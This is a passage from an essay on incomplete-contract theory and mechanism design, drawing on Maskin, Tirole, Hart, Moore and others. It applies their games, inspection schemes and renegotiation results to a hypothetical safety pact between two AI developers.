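u_i(x, y_i, θ)  =  α_i · u_i(π(x), y_i, θ′) + β_i      with α_i > 0,
for both parties i, every action x and every amount of money y_i
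```

Multiplying a party's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant changes the units of measurement but none of the party's choices. A contract is welfare-neutral if, after this conversion of units, it gives each party the same utility in any two equivalent states.

The parties cannot use a message game to distinguish between equivalent states, in which they face the same choices and rank all outcomes, including gambles, the same way. Whatever rules the contract sets, they play the same game in both states, with the same equilibria and utilities.

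Maskin and Tirole give an example in which two parties can't commit to the action they both want because they can't describe it in advance. A shock will make one party lose an amount that the other gains, and either could be the unlucky one. One of the two available actions cancels the shock, and the other doubles it. Beforehand, both parties would like to commit to cancelling. Afterwards, the unlucky party still wants to cancel, but the lucky one wants to double. If they couldn't describe the two actions when they signed, the contract can identify an action only by who prefers it. "The action that party 1 prefers" cancels the shock when party 1 is unlucky and doubles it when party 1 is lucky, so no rule of this kind always cancels. Offering the parties a choice between gambles won't reveal who was unlucky either, because the example assumes that a party's appetite for risk doesn't change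 with its wealth.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the parties lose nothing by keeping to welfare-neutral contracts:

- The relative value of money to the two parties is the same in equivalent states, so α1 = α2. Parties who are neutral towards risk satisfy this. The parties in the shock example don't, because money matters more to whichever of them was unlucky.
- Effort is "unidentified". If one of two equivalent states has come about, the probability that it was the first doesn't depend on what the parties did at date 1.

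The proof replaces the original contract with one that averages over equivalent states. Suppose that when one of two equivalent states occurs, it is the first with probability 1/4, and that a complete contract has A pay B 10 in the first and 50 in the second. Under the new contract, A pays 10 with probability 1/4 and 50 with probability 3/4 in either state, so B still expects 40 overall. The first condition ensures that neither party loses any insurance, and the second that neither loses any reason to invest, because nothing either party did could have changed the odds between the two states.

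According to Maskin and Tirole, virtually all the incomplete-contract models they knew of met both conditions. A safety pact could easily fail the second. If A's past breach no longer affects what either company wants, "A breached" and "A complied" are equivalent states that differ only in what A did. Maskin and Tirole's own examples of a worker who works or shirks, and of a widget whose colour shows which the worker did, fail the condition for the same reason.

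### How much A has to describe

Listing every available safeguard and its value would be a lot of work, even at date 2. Maskin and Tirole avoid most of this work by adding a short round at the start. A proposes one action and one payment. If B accepts, the proposal becomes the outcome. If B refuses, it pays a small fee to a third party, and the two play the full mechanism.

In the risky case, A might propose to use the heavy safeguard and pay 35. B knows that the full mechanism would get it 25, less the small fee meant to stop it from refusing frivolously, so it accepts. A could lower its offer by at most the amount of the fee. As the fee shrinks, the outcome approaches what the contract prescribes, and A has described only one safeguard.

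A second version suits cases where nobody could describe all the actions even afterwards. A announces the payoff functions and a single action, along with that action's number. For a small fee, B can ask which action a given number stands for, or which number a given action has, and can then challenge the answer. This version requires a stronger form of welfare-neutrality, under which the contract must give the same utilities in any two states that offer the same set of possible utilities.

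A pact that worked this way might look ordinary in use. A would write to B proposing a safeguard and a price, B would agree, and the elaborate procedure would stay in an annex. The procedure would still matter, because B's share depends on what B could get by refusing.

### What the theorem was meant to show

Maskin and Tirole objected to a combination of assumptions in papers on incomplete contracts, which supposed that the parties could not describe future events but could calculate what every contract and investment would be worth to them. People who can do that calculation can also write a number-based contract, so the difficulty of describing events cannot by itself explain why their contracts are simple. Maskin and Tirole were not recommending that anyone sign number-based contracts, and they wrote that work of this kind "makes no pretense" that its general mechanisms resemble anything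 people use or should use. Economists could model people as less rational, or they could restrict attention to simple contracts by assumption. Maskin and Tirole saw nothing wrong with the second approach if its users knew its shortcomings.

In his 1999 survey, Tirole called the theorem perhaps more a challenge to modelling than a description of reality. He also objected to the word "unforeseen", because rational parties who know their possible payoffs have foreseen the contingencies in the sense that matters, even if they are "at worst" indescribable.

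Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, instead gave up the assumption that the parties are fully rational. He did so because nobody seems to use these mechanisms, which had already puzzled him and Moore. Eighteen years after the theorem, he still knew of no contract that included one. Some people blame judges for this, but he would have expected smart judges to accept the idea eventually.

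That conclusion may be too quick, because rational parties might also avoid these games for another reason. Aghion and colleagues showed that small doubts about the facts can undo truth-telling, an objection Hart mentions himself. But everyone in the dispute accepts that the theorem assumes a great deal of foresight. Maskin ended his paper by conceding that it "may well be too much to expect" people to forecast their payoffs as the theorem requires.

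*Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) takes a middle position, in which the parties are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". A buyer and a seller have a standard design that they know may be wrong, and each can spend effort looking for a better one before they sign. If they sign for the wrong design, the buyer will have to pay the seller extra to change it later. Describing the better design reveals that it is the right one, so neither party can charge for having thought of it. A seller who spots the problem may therefore prefer to keep quiet and collect the extra payment later. The buyer may put too much effort into the search, just to avoid that payment. Tirole concludes that contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete.

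Developers negotiating a pact would have similar motives. If A foresees a training method that the pact doesn't cover, describing it to B would invite B to close the gap.

Limits on foresight can't fully explain missing clauses, though. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, point out that contracts often omit things that are easy to describe, such as what happens after a breach. Few contracts in 2020 covered pandemics, and the two economists knew of no rush to add such clauses afterwards. They suggest that each clause can become a point of comparison in later disputes about matters the contract doesn't cover. If each party argues from a different clause, they may find it harder to agree than if the contract had contained neither.

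### Can developers forecast payoffs from events they cannot describe?

Under the theorem, A and B do not have to predict future methods and safeguards, but they still have to predict what these will be worth. Their list of possible payoffs must be complete, because the pact specifies outcomes only for payoffs on the list. Suppose a new training method makes the model worth 900 to A, when neither company had considered any figure above 90. A then has no true announcement to make. It can lie, or it can announce nothing, in which case the mechanism leaves the model off and fines A the penalty P. A penalty of 100, which was enough when A could gain at most 90, would no longer deter A from lying.

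The companies also need to start from the same information. In 1999, Tirole doubted that parties would do so when they can't conceive of the events that would produce their payoffs. He thought they probably form expectations about those payoffs by analogy with past situations they know better. Two parties will usually have different situations in mind, and will differ over how far the comparison holds. He expected asymmetric information to be the rule in such cases, and thought talking and bargaining would rarely remove it, except perhaps between parties whose interests align.

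*Indescribability and asymmetric information at the contracting stage* (Kunimoto, 2008) shows that the inability to describe events can matter if the parties have private information both when they sign and when they trade. Maskin and Tirole conjectured, and later work proved, that private information that arises only after signing does not cause this problem. They also conjectured that the theorem would still hold if the parties openly disagreed about the odds. The main danger for a pact is therefore what each company privately knows when it signs.

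AI developers keep much of their research secret. A knows how its unreleased models perform and which research directions look promising, but B can only guess. A would use these facts to estimate what a future method might be worth. A pact that covered one kind of model for one year would need a much shorter list of payoffs than an open-ended one, and there would be less time for something only A knows to make the list wrong.

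## Can a breach be revealed once it no longer changes what either developer wants?

In the sale of the good worth 14 or 10, the test choice worked because the buyer was still waiting for the good, and its quality affected how much he wanted it. A breach of a safety pact may be over by the time B complains. Suppose A ran the forbidden model in March, got what it wanted from the research and switched the model off in April. In May, A wants to pay as little as possible and B wants to receive as much as possible, whether or not A broke the pact. An arbitrator who lets A choose between paying 40 and 50 learns nothing about the breach, because A picks 40 either way.

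Asking cleverer questions doesn't help because, as with Maskin and Tirole's equivalent states, the companies play the same game whether or not A breached. If every equilibrium after a breach makes A pay 90, so does every equilibrium without one. *Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) proves that this holds for any number of stages and any definition of equilibrium. Its example is an injury trial in which the judge wants the defendant to pay exactly the damage he caused. However bad the injury was, the plaintiff wants more money and the defendant wants to pay less, so the judge can't use their competing claims to find out the damage.

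A and B could still tell the truth by habit if the game had several equilibria, as it does under the rule that fines both when their reports differ. But a guilty A would much prefer that both report "clean".

### Shirking workers and coloured widgets

Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem leaves such cases out through its condition of welfare-neutrality. Two examples in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* show what the parties lose when the condition fails. In one of them, party 2 either works or shirks, and the parties later choose between two actions. The payoffs below, party 1's first, already count the effort of working, which costs party 2 one unit:

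| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party 2 worked | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Party 2 shirked | 0, 2 | 2, 5 |

The physical actions behind the two options depend on whether party 2 worked. If the parties can describe these actions when they sign, the contract can prescribe option 2 if party 2 worked and option 1 if it shirked. Party 2 then gets 4 if it works and 2 if it shirks, so it works, and party 1 gets 5.

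If they cannot describe the actions, the contract can pick one out only by what the parties think of it. Both of them prefer option 2 in both rows, and by the same margins. Whatever game they play, it leads to option 1 with some probability λ, and λ is the same in both rows. Party 2 therefore compares

```
work:    λ + 4(1 − λ)
shirk:  2λ + 5(1 − λ)
```

Party 2 gets 1 more by shirking, whatever the value of λ, so it shirks. The best the two can then reach is 2 for party 1 and 5 for party 2. Shirking has reduced party 1's payoff by 3 and raised party 2's by 1.

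In the other example, party 2 makes a widget for party 1. Working makes high quality more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The widget comes out blue if party 2 worked and red if it shirked, and nobody cares about the colour. A contract that mentions the colour can pay party 2 a fixed wage for a blue widget and nothing for a red one, so party 2 bears no risk if it works. If nobody foresaw the colours, the pay has to depend on quality instead. Suppose the effort of working is as bad for party 2 as losing 4 in pay, and working raises the chance of high quality from 50 to 90 percent. The bonus for high quality then has to be at least 10, and party 2 will miss it 10 percent of the time even if it works.

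Maskin and Tirole conclude that when a measure of past performance no longer affects what anyone wants, the parties cannot elicit it from each other afterwards, so they must be able to describe it in advance. A and B could therefore agree at the outset on what would indicate a breach. For example, the pact could require an outside computing supplier to sign a record of each large job that A runs, and treat a missing record as a breach. That would help only with breaches whose traces the companies can foresee.

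### Does the breach leave anything behind in A's preferences?

The obstacle is weaker while a breach is still going on. Suppose A is using the forbidden model, which is worth 30 to it each month, and B challenges A's denial. The arbitrator could ask A either to pay 10 or to keep the model off for a month. A would pay to keep using the model. If A had kept the pact, it would not be using the model yet, so it would agree to leave it off. This is an ordinary test choice, provided the arbitrator can check that the model is off. It stops working once A has finished with the model, so a pact would benefit from short deadlines for challenges.

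A finished breach could also have made A richer. A choice between gambles could in principle reveal this, as it does for Moore and Repullo's two partners, but the method seems hopeless for a large company. A company worth $100 billion with logarithmic utility, which economists often use to model attitudes to risk, would pay about $501 million to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $10 billion. If a breach had made it $100 million richer, it would pay about half a million dollars less. The arbitrator would have to offer gambles of $10 billion and price them to within half a million dollars, and any other change in A's wealth that month would obscure the difference.

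### Tests that depend on a later event

A past breach can still change what A wants if it changes the odds of something a court can verify later. Suppose that unsafe internal use raises the chance of a publicly reported accident at A over the next year from 2 to 10 percent. After a challenge, A must either pay 5 now or promise to pay 100 if such an accident happens. The expected cost of the promise is 2 for an innocent A and 10 for a guilty one, so an innocent A makes the promise and a guilty one pays the 5. The breach reverses A's preference because any accident is still in the future.

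Both companies would have to know these odds fairly well. If the true figures were 1 and 3 percent, even a guilty A would expect to lose only 3 by making the promise, so it would make the promise and appear innocent.

Economists have studied a similar situation in employment for decades. In *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents*, Ma (1988) considers an employer who cannot monitor any of several workers. If the workers can see one another's actions, some mechanism has the first-best result, the one the employer could get by watching everybody, as its only perfect equilibrium. Ma also uses two examples to show that if the workers cannot see one another's actions, merely offering the best pay rules typically leaves several equilibria.

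Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, work out how much such a report can be worth. An architect draws up a blueprint, and a builder learns from it whether the architect worked hard. The employer sees only whether the finished project succeeds. The workers have no savings, so the employer can withhold pay but cannot fine them. Write p11 for the chance of success if both work, p01 if only the builder works and p10 if only the architect does, and c1 and c2 for the architect's and the builder's costs of effort. If the builder reports on the architect, these payments after a success are enough:

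```
Architect:  c1 / p11             if the builder reports hard work, otherwise nothing
Builder:    c2 / (p11 − p10)     whatever the builder reports
```

Suppose the three chances are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and effort costs the architect 4 and the builder 3. The employer then pays the architect 5 and the builder 10 for a success, or 12 in total on average. If neither worker could see the other's effort, the architect's bonus would have to be 4/(0.8 − 0.6) = 20, and the average total would be 24.

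The builder gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth about the architect, so an architect who has shirked can bribe him to keep quiet. Baliga and Sjöström find that when the workers can sign side deals and everybody can see the reports and wages, the employer does as well without reports, by paying for results and letting the workers contract with each other. Keeping the reports secret makes bribery harder, because the architect can't check whether the builder has kept his word. Secrecy fails if the employer can collude too, because the employer would then persuade the builder to send whichever report keeps the architect's wages lowest.

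*Implementing action profiles when agents collude* similarly concludes that the first-best result can't be achieved when workers can collude. A lasting relationship looks more promising. In *Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents*, Chandrasekher constructs collusion-proof contracts for workers who report on each other indefinitely, and everyone's payoffs approach the first-best as the parties become more patient. A safety pact meant partly to protect the public is vulnerable to the same kind of collusion, because the public isn't present when A and B decide what to report.

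### Evidence that the guilty party holds

The proof that opened this section assumed that neither company can prove anything. Ben-Porath and Lipman add a list of what each party could prove in each state of the world. If everyone's preferences are the same in two states, a contract can treat those states differently only if someone's list differs between them, a condition they call measurability. They also prove that this condition is sufficient for two parties, whatever their preferences, if the stakes are limited and the contract can impose fines above that limit.

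It is often hard to prove a negative. In Ben-Porath and Lipman's example, a pianist can prove that she plays by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove it, because a pianist could hit wrong notes on purpose. Compliance is hard to prove for the same reason, since A would have to show that the model never ran without its safeguards. A breach is easier to prove, but the proof is probably in A's own logs, and a guilty A would likely withhold them.

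Ben-Porath and Lipman's game gives A a reason to hand them over. A reports "breach" and pays 90, or reports "clean". If B challenges a report of "clean", the 90 stays unpaid, but these payments follow:

| A's response to the challenge | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over proof of a breach | pays 100 | receives 100 |
| Hands over nothing | pays 101 | pays 100 |

By this point a guilty A has lost at least 100 whatever it does, so it hands over the logs to save 1. An innocent A has no such logs. B can therefore count on winning a true challenge and losing a false one, so a guilty A is better off paying the 90 at the start.

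The discount of 1 is too small for a real company, because others might read the logs. If the logs exposed A to lawsuits that would cost it 30, the discount would have to be more than 30. It couldn't be much more, or an innocent A would forge evidence against itself to collect the discount. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that their results still hold if forgery has any cost at all. If forging the logs cost an innocent A 5, on top of the same lawsuits, any discount between 30 and 35 would work. But whoever drafts the pact would have to estimate both costs closely.

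A could also delete the logs before B says anything. A would then have no evidence to present, whether or not there had been a breach, and the original obstacle would return.

In *Implementation with evidence* (2012), Kartik and Tercieux define evidence more broadly, as any act that is more burdensome for a party in one state than in another. Their standard example is education, because a degree takes an able student less effort than a weak one and is therefore evidence of ability even if the courses are useless. They extend Maskin's monotonicity condition to combinations of outcomes and evidence, and find that a one-round game can implement a rule only if the rule meets this weaker condition. Their main positive result requires at least three parties, so it doesn't cover A and B on their own. They also find that using hard evidence requires being able to reward the party that produces it.

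### A small preference for honesty

B may prefer to tell the truth when it has nothing to gain from lying. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, show that even a tiny preference of this kind can be enough to reveal the truth when two parties' other preferences don't depend on what happened.

In this game, A and B report at the same time. Only A's report decides whether A pays B the 90. If the reports differ, A also pays a fine of 100 to a third party. B's report never affects B's money, so a slight preference for honesty is enough to make B report the truth. If A has committed a breach, it knows that B will report "breach". A would then pay 100 if it reported "clean" but only 90 if it reported "breach", so it reports "breach".

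The reasoning takes two steps, and A needs to predict only that B won't lie for no reason. Kartik and colleagues consider this a major advantage because small doubts about the facts don't lead to bad outcomes, as they can in the three-stage games. The same method works wherever the contract can punish one party without making the other better or worse off, a condition they call separable punishment.

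B has to be indifferent to A's fine, though, and a competitor may not be. B could also announce in advance that it will report a breach whatever A does. If A believed this, it would pay B 90 rather than lose 100, even though it had done nothing wrong. Also, particular people write a company's report, and the company may care less about their honesty than about its lawyers' advice. Having a named officer sign the report under oath might help.

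### An illustration: settle or be inspected

An inspection can be the later event that a test choice needs, because a guilty company has more to fear from it than an innocent one. The following design for A and B illustrates this with invented figures, in millions of dollars, and assumes that each company cares only about its own money.

```
A reports "breach"  ->  A pays B 90
A reports "clean"
    B lets it stand  ->  nobody pays
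    B challenges     ->  A pays 60 to the third party, then:
        settles             ->  A pays B 40
        accepts inspection  ->  B pays a fine of 20 to the third party,
                                and an inspector examines A
```

An inspection costs A 5 in staff time and disruption. The inspector finds a real breach with probability 0.6, and wrongly finds one with probability 0.05 if there was none. A finding costs A a further 100, none of which goes to B. B pays its 20 as soon as A accepts the inspection, whatever the inspector later finds. The average payoffs, A's first, are:

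| Course of play | A breached | A complied |
|---|---|---|
| A reports "breach" | −90, 90 | −90, 90 |
| A reports "clean", no challenge | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Challenge, A settles | −100, 40 | −100, 40 |
| Challenge, A accepts inspection | −125, −20 | −70, −20 |

The payoffs leave out A's gain from the breach, which A keeps in every row. Without the last row, the two columns would be identical, and no game could be used to distinguish a breach from compliance.

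Backward induction starts with A's choice after a challenge. A loses the 60 whichever option it chooses, so only the further losses matter. A guilty A expects to lose 5 + 0.6 × 100 = 65 from an inspection, so it settles for 40. An innocent A expects to lose only 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10, so it accepts the inspection. B foresees both choices. It gains 40 by challenging a false report and loses 20 by challenging a true one, so it challenges only false reports. A guilty A therefore confesses, because it would lose 60 + 40 = 100 by reporting "clean" and loses 90 by confessing. An innocent A reports "clean", and B does not challenge it.

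This game could work even with quite a poor inspector. If one company in ten breached its pact and the inspector examined all ten, only about 57 percent of the findings would be correct, which is weak support for a penalty of 100. But the game depends on what A expects an inspection to find, and A knows whether it is guilty. With a settlement of 40, the test works as long as the inspector catches more than 35 percent of real breaches and wrongly accuses fewer than 35 percent of innocent companies.

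### What the fine adds and what it costs

A guilty A that faced only an inspection would lose 65 on average. The fine of 60 raises the cost of lying to 100, which allows the pact to charge 90 for a confession. The companies could get the same effect by raising the penalty for a finding to about 142, so that an inspection would cost a guilty A 90 on average and an innocent one only about 12. Such a pact would still need a rule for when to inspect. Inspecting all the time would be expensive, and if B could demand inspections for free, it could use them to harass A. The message game makes B pay for accusing an innocent A, and it requires no inspections if both companies play as predicted.

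Even at 90, the price of a confession is too low to deter the breach described at the start, which was worth $100 million to A. A would breach, confess and keep 10. Raising the fine to 120 and the price of a confession to 150 would fix this. Lying would then cost 160, so A would still rather confess if it had breached.

Larger fines do more harm to an innocent A when B challenges by mistake. In the original version, a mistaken challenge costs A 70, which is the fine of 60 plus an average of 10 from the inspection. With a fine of 120, it costs A 130. Mistakes could be fairly common, because B profits on average from any challenge it thinks has more than a one in three chance of being right. Raising that threshold to 90 percent would require raising B's fine from 20 to 360.

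It would seem fairer to give A its 60 back when the inspector finds nothing, and doing so cuts the average cost of a mistaken challenge to an innocent A from 70 to 13. The refund has to depend on what the inspector finds. If A got the money back just for accepting an inspection, a guilty A would accept it too, since it would then lose 65 instead of the 100 that settling costs. When the refund depends on the finding, a guilty A loses 101 on average if it accepts an inspection and 100 if it settles, so it still settles, though only just. If the inspector caught 59 percent of breaches instead of 60, a guilty A would accept the inspection. A pact with a better inspector could safely offer this refund, and such an inspector would probably be worth paying for.

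Also, with the price at 90, A will confess only if B rarely misses a breach. If B challenges a breach with probability *q*, lying costs A 100*q* on average, so confessing costs no more than lying only if *q* is at least 0.9. An A that expected B to miss one breach in five would report "clean" and lose 80 on average. The pact would still deter breaches worth less than 80, but A would stop confessing. Raising the fine to 140 would lower the required probability to one half. But a mistaken challenge would then cost an innocent A 150, so A would confess to something it hadn't done if it thought such a challenge more than 60 percent likely.

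### An inspector who is never called

The design depends on a credible threat of inspection, although no inspection should ever happen. If A thought the inspector would never turn up, or would find nothing, it would accept an inspection whether or not it was guilty. B would then lose 20 on every challenge and stop making them, so A could lie without penalty. The companies would therefore have to keep an inspector on retainer, with agreed rights to enter offices, read logs and interview staff, and continue paying for this even in years when nobody used it.

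Outside bodies do investigate AI developers. In April 2025, for example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train the Grok models. But an inspector hired by A and B would lack a regulator's statutory powers and have only those the pact gave it. The auditors that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire might serve as inspectors, if their contracts let them respond to a particular accusation as well as carry out general reviews.

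If A is guilty, it can also make the inspector's work harder by deleting logs and reassigning staff. If this cut the chance of a finding from 60 to 30 percent, an inspection would cost A only 35 on average, less than the settlement of 40. A would then accept the inspection, and B's challenge would fail. The pact could guard against this by listing the records A must keep and counting a missing record as a finding. A court can check whether a record exists, even if it can't tell what a missing one would have shown.

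## What if the parties renegotiate instead of paying the fines?

The argument for the sale rests on the assumption that nobody renegotiates. But after a failed challenge, the buyer and the seller would rather split the 18 in fines between themselves than give it to a third party. The settle-or-be-inspected game has the same weakness because it also sends fines to an outsider.

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* explains how this can make a valid challenge fail. Maskin and Tirole point out that the accused party can expect a share of any fine that the two of them rescue from the third party, so it may want the challenge to fail even when the accusation is true. In the sale, take a buyer who has announced "low" for a high-quality good, and let the two split equally whatever they save:

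| Course of play, quality high | Fines paid | Fines renegotiated |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer announces "high" | 0, 14 | 0, 14 |
| Buyer announces "low", no challenge | 4, 10 | 4, 10 |
| Challenge, buyer buys at 6 | −1, 15 | −1, 15 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | −2, −2 | 7, 7 |

A challenged liar now refuses the good, because refusing brings him 7 and buying costs him 1. The seller would get 7 if she challenged him and 10 if she kept quiet, so she keeps quiet. The buyer therefore lies and pays 10 for a good worth 14. The two never renegotiate, because the seller expects that they would after a challenge, and that is enough to deter her from making one.

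### Renegotiation as a known function

In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) model renegotiation as a function *h* that applies to every outcome a contract prescribes. If the contract prescribes outcome *a* in state θ, the parties end up with *h*(*a*, θ) instead. They assume that both parties can predict *h*, that it always leads to an efficient outcome, and that it never leaves anyone worse off than *a* would. For example, the parties might split the gains from renegotiation equally, or all the gains might go to whichever party can make a final offer.

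The designer must find a game that still works after *h* has replaced every outcome. The details of the bargaining can matter a great deal. In one of Maskin and Moore's examples, a party must choose between *a* and *b*, and in state θ it prefers *a* to *b* but likes a third outcome, *c*, most. If the parties would renegotiate *b* to *a*, the game still works. If they would renegotiate *b* to *c*, the party picks *b* to get *c*, which removes the preference reversal that the test choice relied on. Maskin and Moore conclude, however, that the loss of effective punishments is usually the more serious problem.

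Their main example is an investment. Using the numbers from the sale, suppose the seller can spend 3 to raise the good's value to the buyer from 10 to 14, and the good is worth nothing to her. The investment is worth making, since it costs 3 and creates 4. If the contract fixes a price just under 14 and lets the buyer refuse, he can refuse even a high-quality good, then bargain the price down to 7. Without the investment, he would have bargained it down to 5. Spending 3 raises the seller's price by only 2, so she doesn't invest.

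No cleverer contract helps. Let both parties report the quality, and consider what happens if the buyer reports "low" and the seller "high". The contract might order a sale at price *p*1 with probability λ, and otherwise no sale and a payment of *p*0. After an order of no sale, they trade anyway and split the value. The prices that the contract achieves for each quality must then satisfy:

```
p(high) ≤ λ·p1 + (1 − λ)(p0 + 7)     or the buyer would report "low"
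p(low)  ≥ λ·p1 + (1 − λ)(p0 + 5)     or the seller would report "high"
```

so  p(high) − p(low) ≤ 2(1 − λ) ≤ 2
```

With no contract, the two prices would be 7 and 5, which also differ by 2. Maskin and Moore conclude that no contract can return to the seller more than "fifty cents of every dollar" of benefit she gives the buyer. A safeguard that A pays for and B benefits from is an investment of the same kind.

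Inequalities like these are necessary for any two parties. Maskin and Moore prove that they are also sufficient if the parties are risk-neutral and money is equally useful to both. Then every renegotiated outcome gives the parties the same total payoff, so whatever one loses the other gains. A contract can still achieve some things, but it can no longer punish both parties at once.

### When the best contract is hardly better than none

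*Complexity and Renegotiation* (Segal, 1999) and *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) reach a harsher result for complicated dealings. In both models, a risk-neutral buyer and seller will trade one of many candidate goods, but they learn which one is worth trading only after they have signed the contract and invested. No court can verify the values and costs, and nothing can stop the two from renegotiating. As the number of candidate goods grows, the advantage of the best possible contract over no contract shrinks towards zero.

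A contract that names one good in advance will almost certainly name the wrong one, and the parties then have to bargain over the right one much as if they had signed nothing. A message game could identify the right good if it could punish lies, but any fine one party pays goes to the other, who then has a reason to provoke it. A and B would be in a similar position if they had to choose among hundreds of possible safeguards they could not yet rank.

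Hart and Moore wrote their paper partly to answer Maskin and Tirole's criticism that the theory of incomplete contracts lacked foundations. Maskin and Tirole accept that an inability to describe future actions is more likely to matter when the parties can renegotiate, because the designer can no longer threaten them with bad outcomes. But they dispute the premise that rational parties can't stop themselves from renegotiating. Maskin and Moore, who wrote *Implementation and Renegotiation* together, were on opposite sides of this argument.

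A preprint by Evans proposes a solution that changes how the parties renegotiate instead of forbidding them to. He studies a general setting that includes Segal's, but models renegotiation as bargaining with no fixed end. The contract lets one party set the terms of trade and gives the other an option to accept them that never expires. The bargaining then has several equilibria, and the parties can reward a good investment by moving to one that favours the investor. This depends on the parties expecting the right equilibrium, which is a demanding assumption for two competitors. Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, take a more cautious approach and look for mechanisms that work under a variety of bargaining procedures.

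### Can the third party be trusted?

Maskin and Moore show that a third party who signs the contract largely solves the renegotiation problem, even if he knows nothing about the facts. A fine paid to him stays among the three signatories, so they can't all gain by cancelling it. He would have to agree to give it up, and he has no reason to.

But the third party does have a reason to make deals of his own. Suppose a buyer has lied about a high-quality good and been challenged. Refusing the good instead of buying it costs the buyer only 1 but raises the third party's income from 0 to 18, so both would gain if the third party paid the buyer 5 to refuse. The seller could make a similar deal when the quality is low. With the payoffs used earlier, falsely challenging an honest buyer would cost her 14 and bring the third party 18, leaving the two of them a joint gain of 4 at the buyer's expense.

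Hart and Moore raised this objection to third-party schemes, and Baliga and Sjöström answered it in *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009). According to a 2006 draft of Evans's *Mechanism Design with Renegotiation and Costly Messages*, their reply holds when the original contract has the same tools as the collusive deals and can use secret messages and payments. The parties to a sale, or the members of a team, can then reach the best outcome without collusion. The secrecy requirement seems awkward for A and B, since regulators or the public would find it hard to trust a safety pact that moved money secretly.

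A charity or a public body might be less likely to agree to such a deal than a private recipient. But a recipient that A has promised a donation is no longer neutral. A pact could also name several recipients and choose one by lot after the game ends, so A wouldn't know whom to approach.

### Making the original contract stick

Maskin and Tirole suggest that the parties register their contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator, much as parties to labour disputes already do. The arbitrator would collect the fines even if both parties later asked to cancel them, but wouldn't know if the recipient had privately promised to hand half of them back.

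Courts have been reluctant to enforce clauses that forbid changes to a contract. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) cites *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919), in which Justice Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Whether courts would enforce the fines themselves is a separate question.

Maskin and Tirole also suggest a way to deter renegotiation without forbidding it. Under the original contract, if either party produces evidence of a second deal, that deal is void and the other party must pay them a large penalty. Suppose the buyer and seller agree to split the 18 equally, and the penalty for a side deal is 50. If both keep quiet, each gains 9. If only the buyer reveals the deal, he gains 50 and the seller loses 50. If both reveal it, the penalties cancel out and they are left as they were before the side deal. Each does better by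 revealing the deal whatever the other does, so neither should trust the other enough to make one.

Oliver Hart pointed out a loophole to Maskin and Tirole. The buyer and seller could each make a deal with a middleman, and these would be first contracts rather than second ones. They reply that the clause can also cover sets of outside contracts with the same effect, or that the contract can ban dealings with outsiders after a party has departed from the expected play. To prevent collusion with the recipient of the fines, the clause would have to reward him too for exposing a bribe. None of these measures covers an understanding that leaves no evidence, and two companies that expect to deal with each other for years may need nothing in writing.

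In a newer proposal, *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani (2019) note that parties often renegotiate agreed damages once something has triggered them. They propose using a smart contract, which is a program that makes payments automatically, and running it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is extremely difficult to alter. They argue that neither the parties nor the courts could then interfere with the damages. They also accept that governments could ban such contracts and that the contracts don't remove the need for common knowledge. Both disclosed that they had worked with blockchain companies.

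In the sale, the result depends on whether the program pays out at the moment the buyer chooses. If it does, he can't refuse the good and then recover his share of the fines, so a challenged liar buys, as the original theory predicted. The two can still bargain before he chooses, but this does little harm. After a false challenge to an honest buyer, each would be about to end up with −4. To avoid that, they might agree that he will buy the good after all and split the saving, leaving each with 5. The seller would still have done better to leave the announcement unchallenged and collect 10.

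Software can also send the fines to an address that nobody controls, which would leave no third party to collude with. But A and B would have to deposit the full amount of the fines in advance, and nobody could reverse a payment caused by a mistake in the program.

Attar and colleagues use a random device to make it risky to offer to renegotiate. A party who receives such an offer reports it privately to the mechanism, which then secretly makes her existing terms better or worse. She accepts the new offer only if her existing terms have become worse, so the other side's offer succeeds only when that side loses by it. Attar and colleagues prove that this prevents renegotiation, and show that smart contracts could run the scheme without a trusted mediator. However, their main model is of an employer who cannot see a worker's effort, whereas B knows what A has done.

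### Punishing with risk

The mechanism in Maskin and Tirole's Theorem 3 keeps all the money between the two parties and punishes a false challenge with a gamble. The theorem assumes that both parties are risk-averse, that payments can be as large as necessary, and that the parties can describe some fallback action that is always available. The contract must also be efficient and satisfy a stricter version of welfare-neutrality that accounts for how the parties would renegotiate. The parties can then obtain the payoffs they want in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though they can renegotiate and can't describe the possible states in advance.

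When a challenge fails, the challenger pays the accused a random amount. Here is a gamble for A and B, in millions of dollars, for a case in which B has challenged A:

```
Heads:  B pays A 173
Tails:  A pays B  60
```

On average, B pays A about 56. Suppose each company's utility from a gain of *x* is −exp(−*x*/100), a standard formula for risk aversion. The uncertainty is then as bad for each company as a certain loss of about 56. This cancels A's average gain, so the gamble is worth nothing to A, and a guilty A has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. For B, it adds to the average loss, making the gamble as bad as a certain loss of about 113.

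The companies could try to replace the gamble with a fixed payment before anyone tosses the coin. If B's challenge is valid, B expects it to succeed without a gamble, so it has no reason to pay A to cancel one. If the challenge is false, both would like to cancel the gamble, but B bargains from a weak position and would still end up about 56 worse off if they split the benefit equally. The coin toss must follow A's choice immediately. Otherwise, a guilty A could make the challenge fail and then demand money to cancel the gamble. Maskin and Moore prove a more general version of this result, but disagree with each other about whether such an instant gamble is practical.

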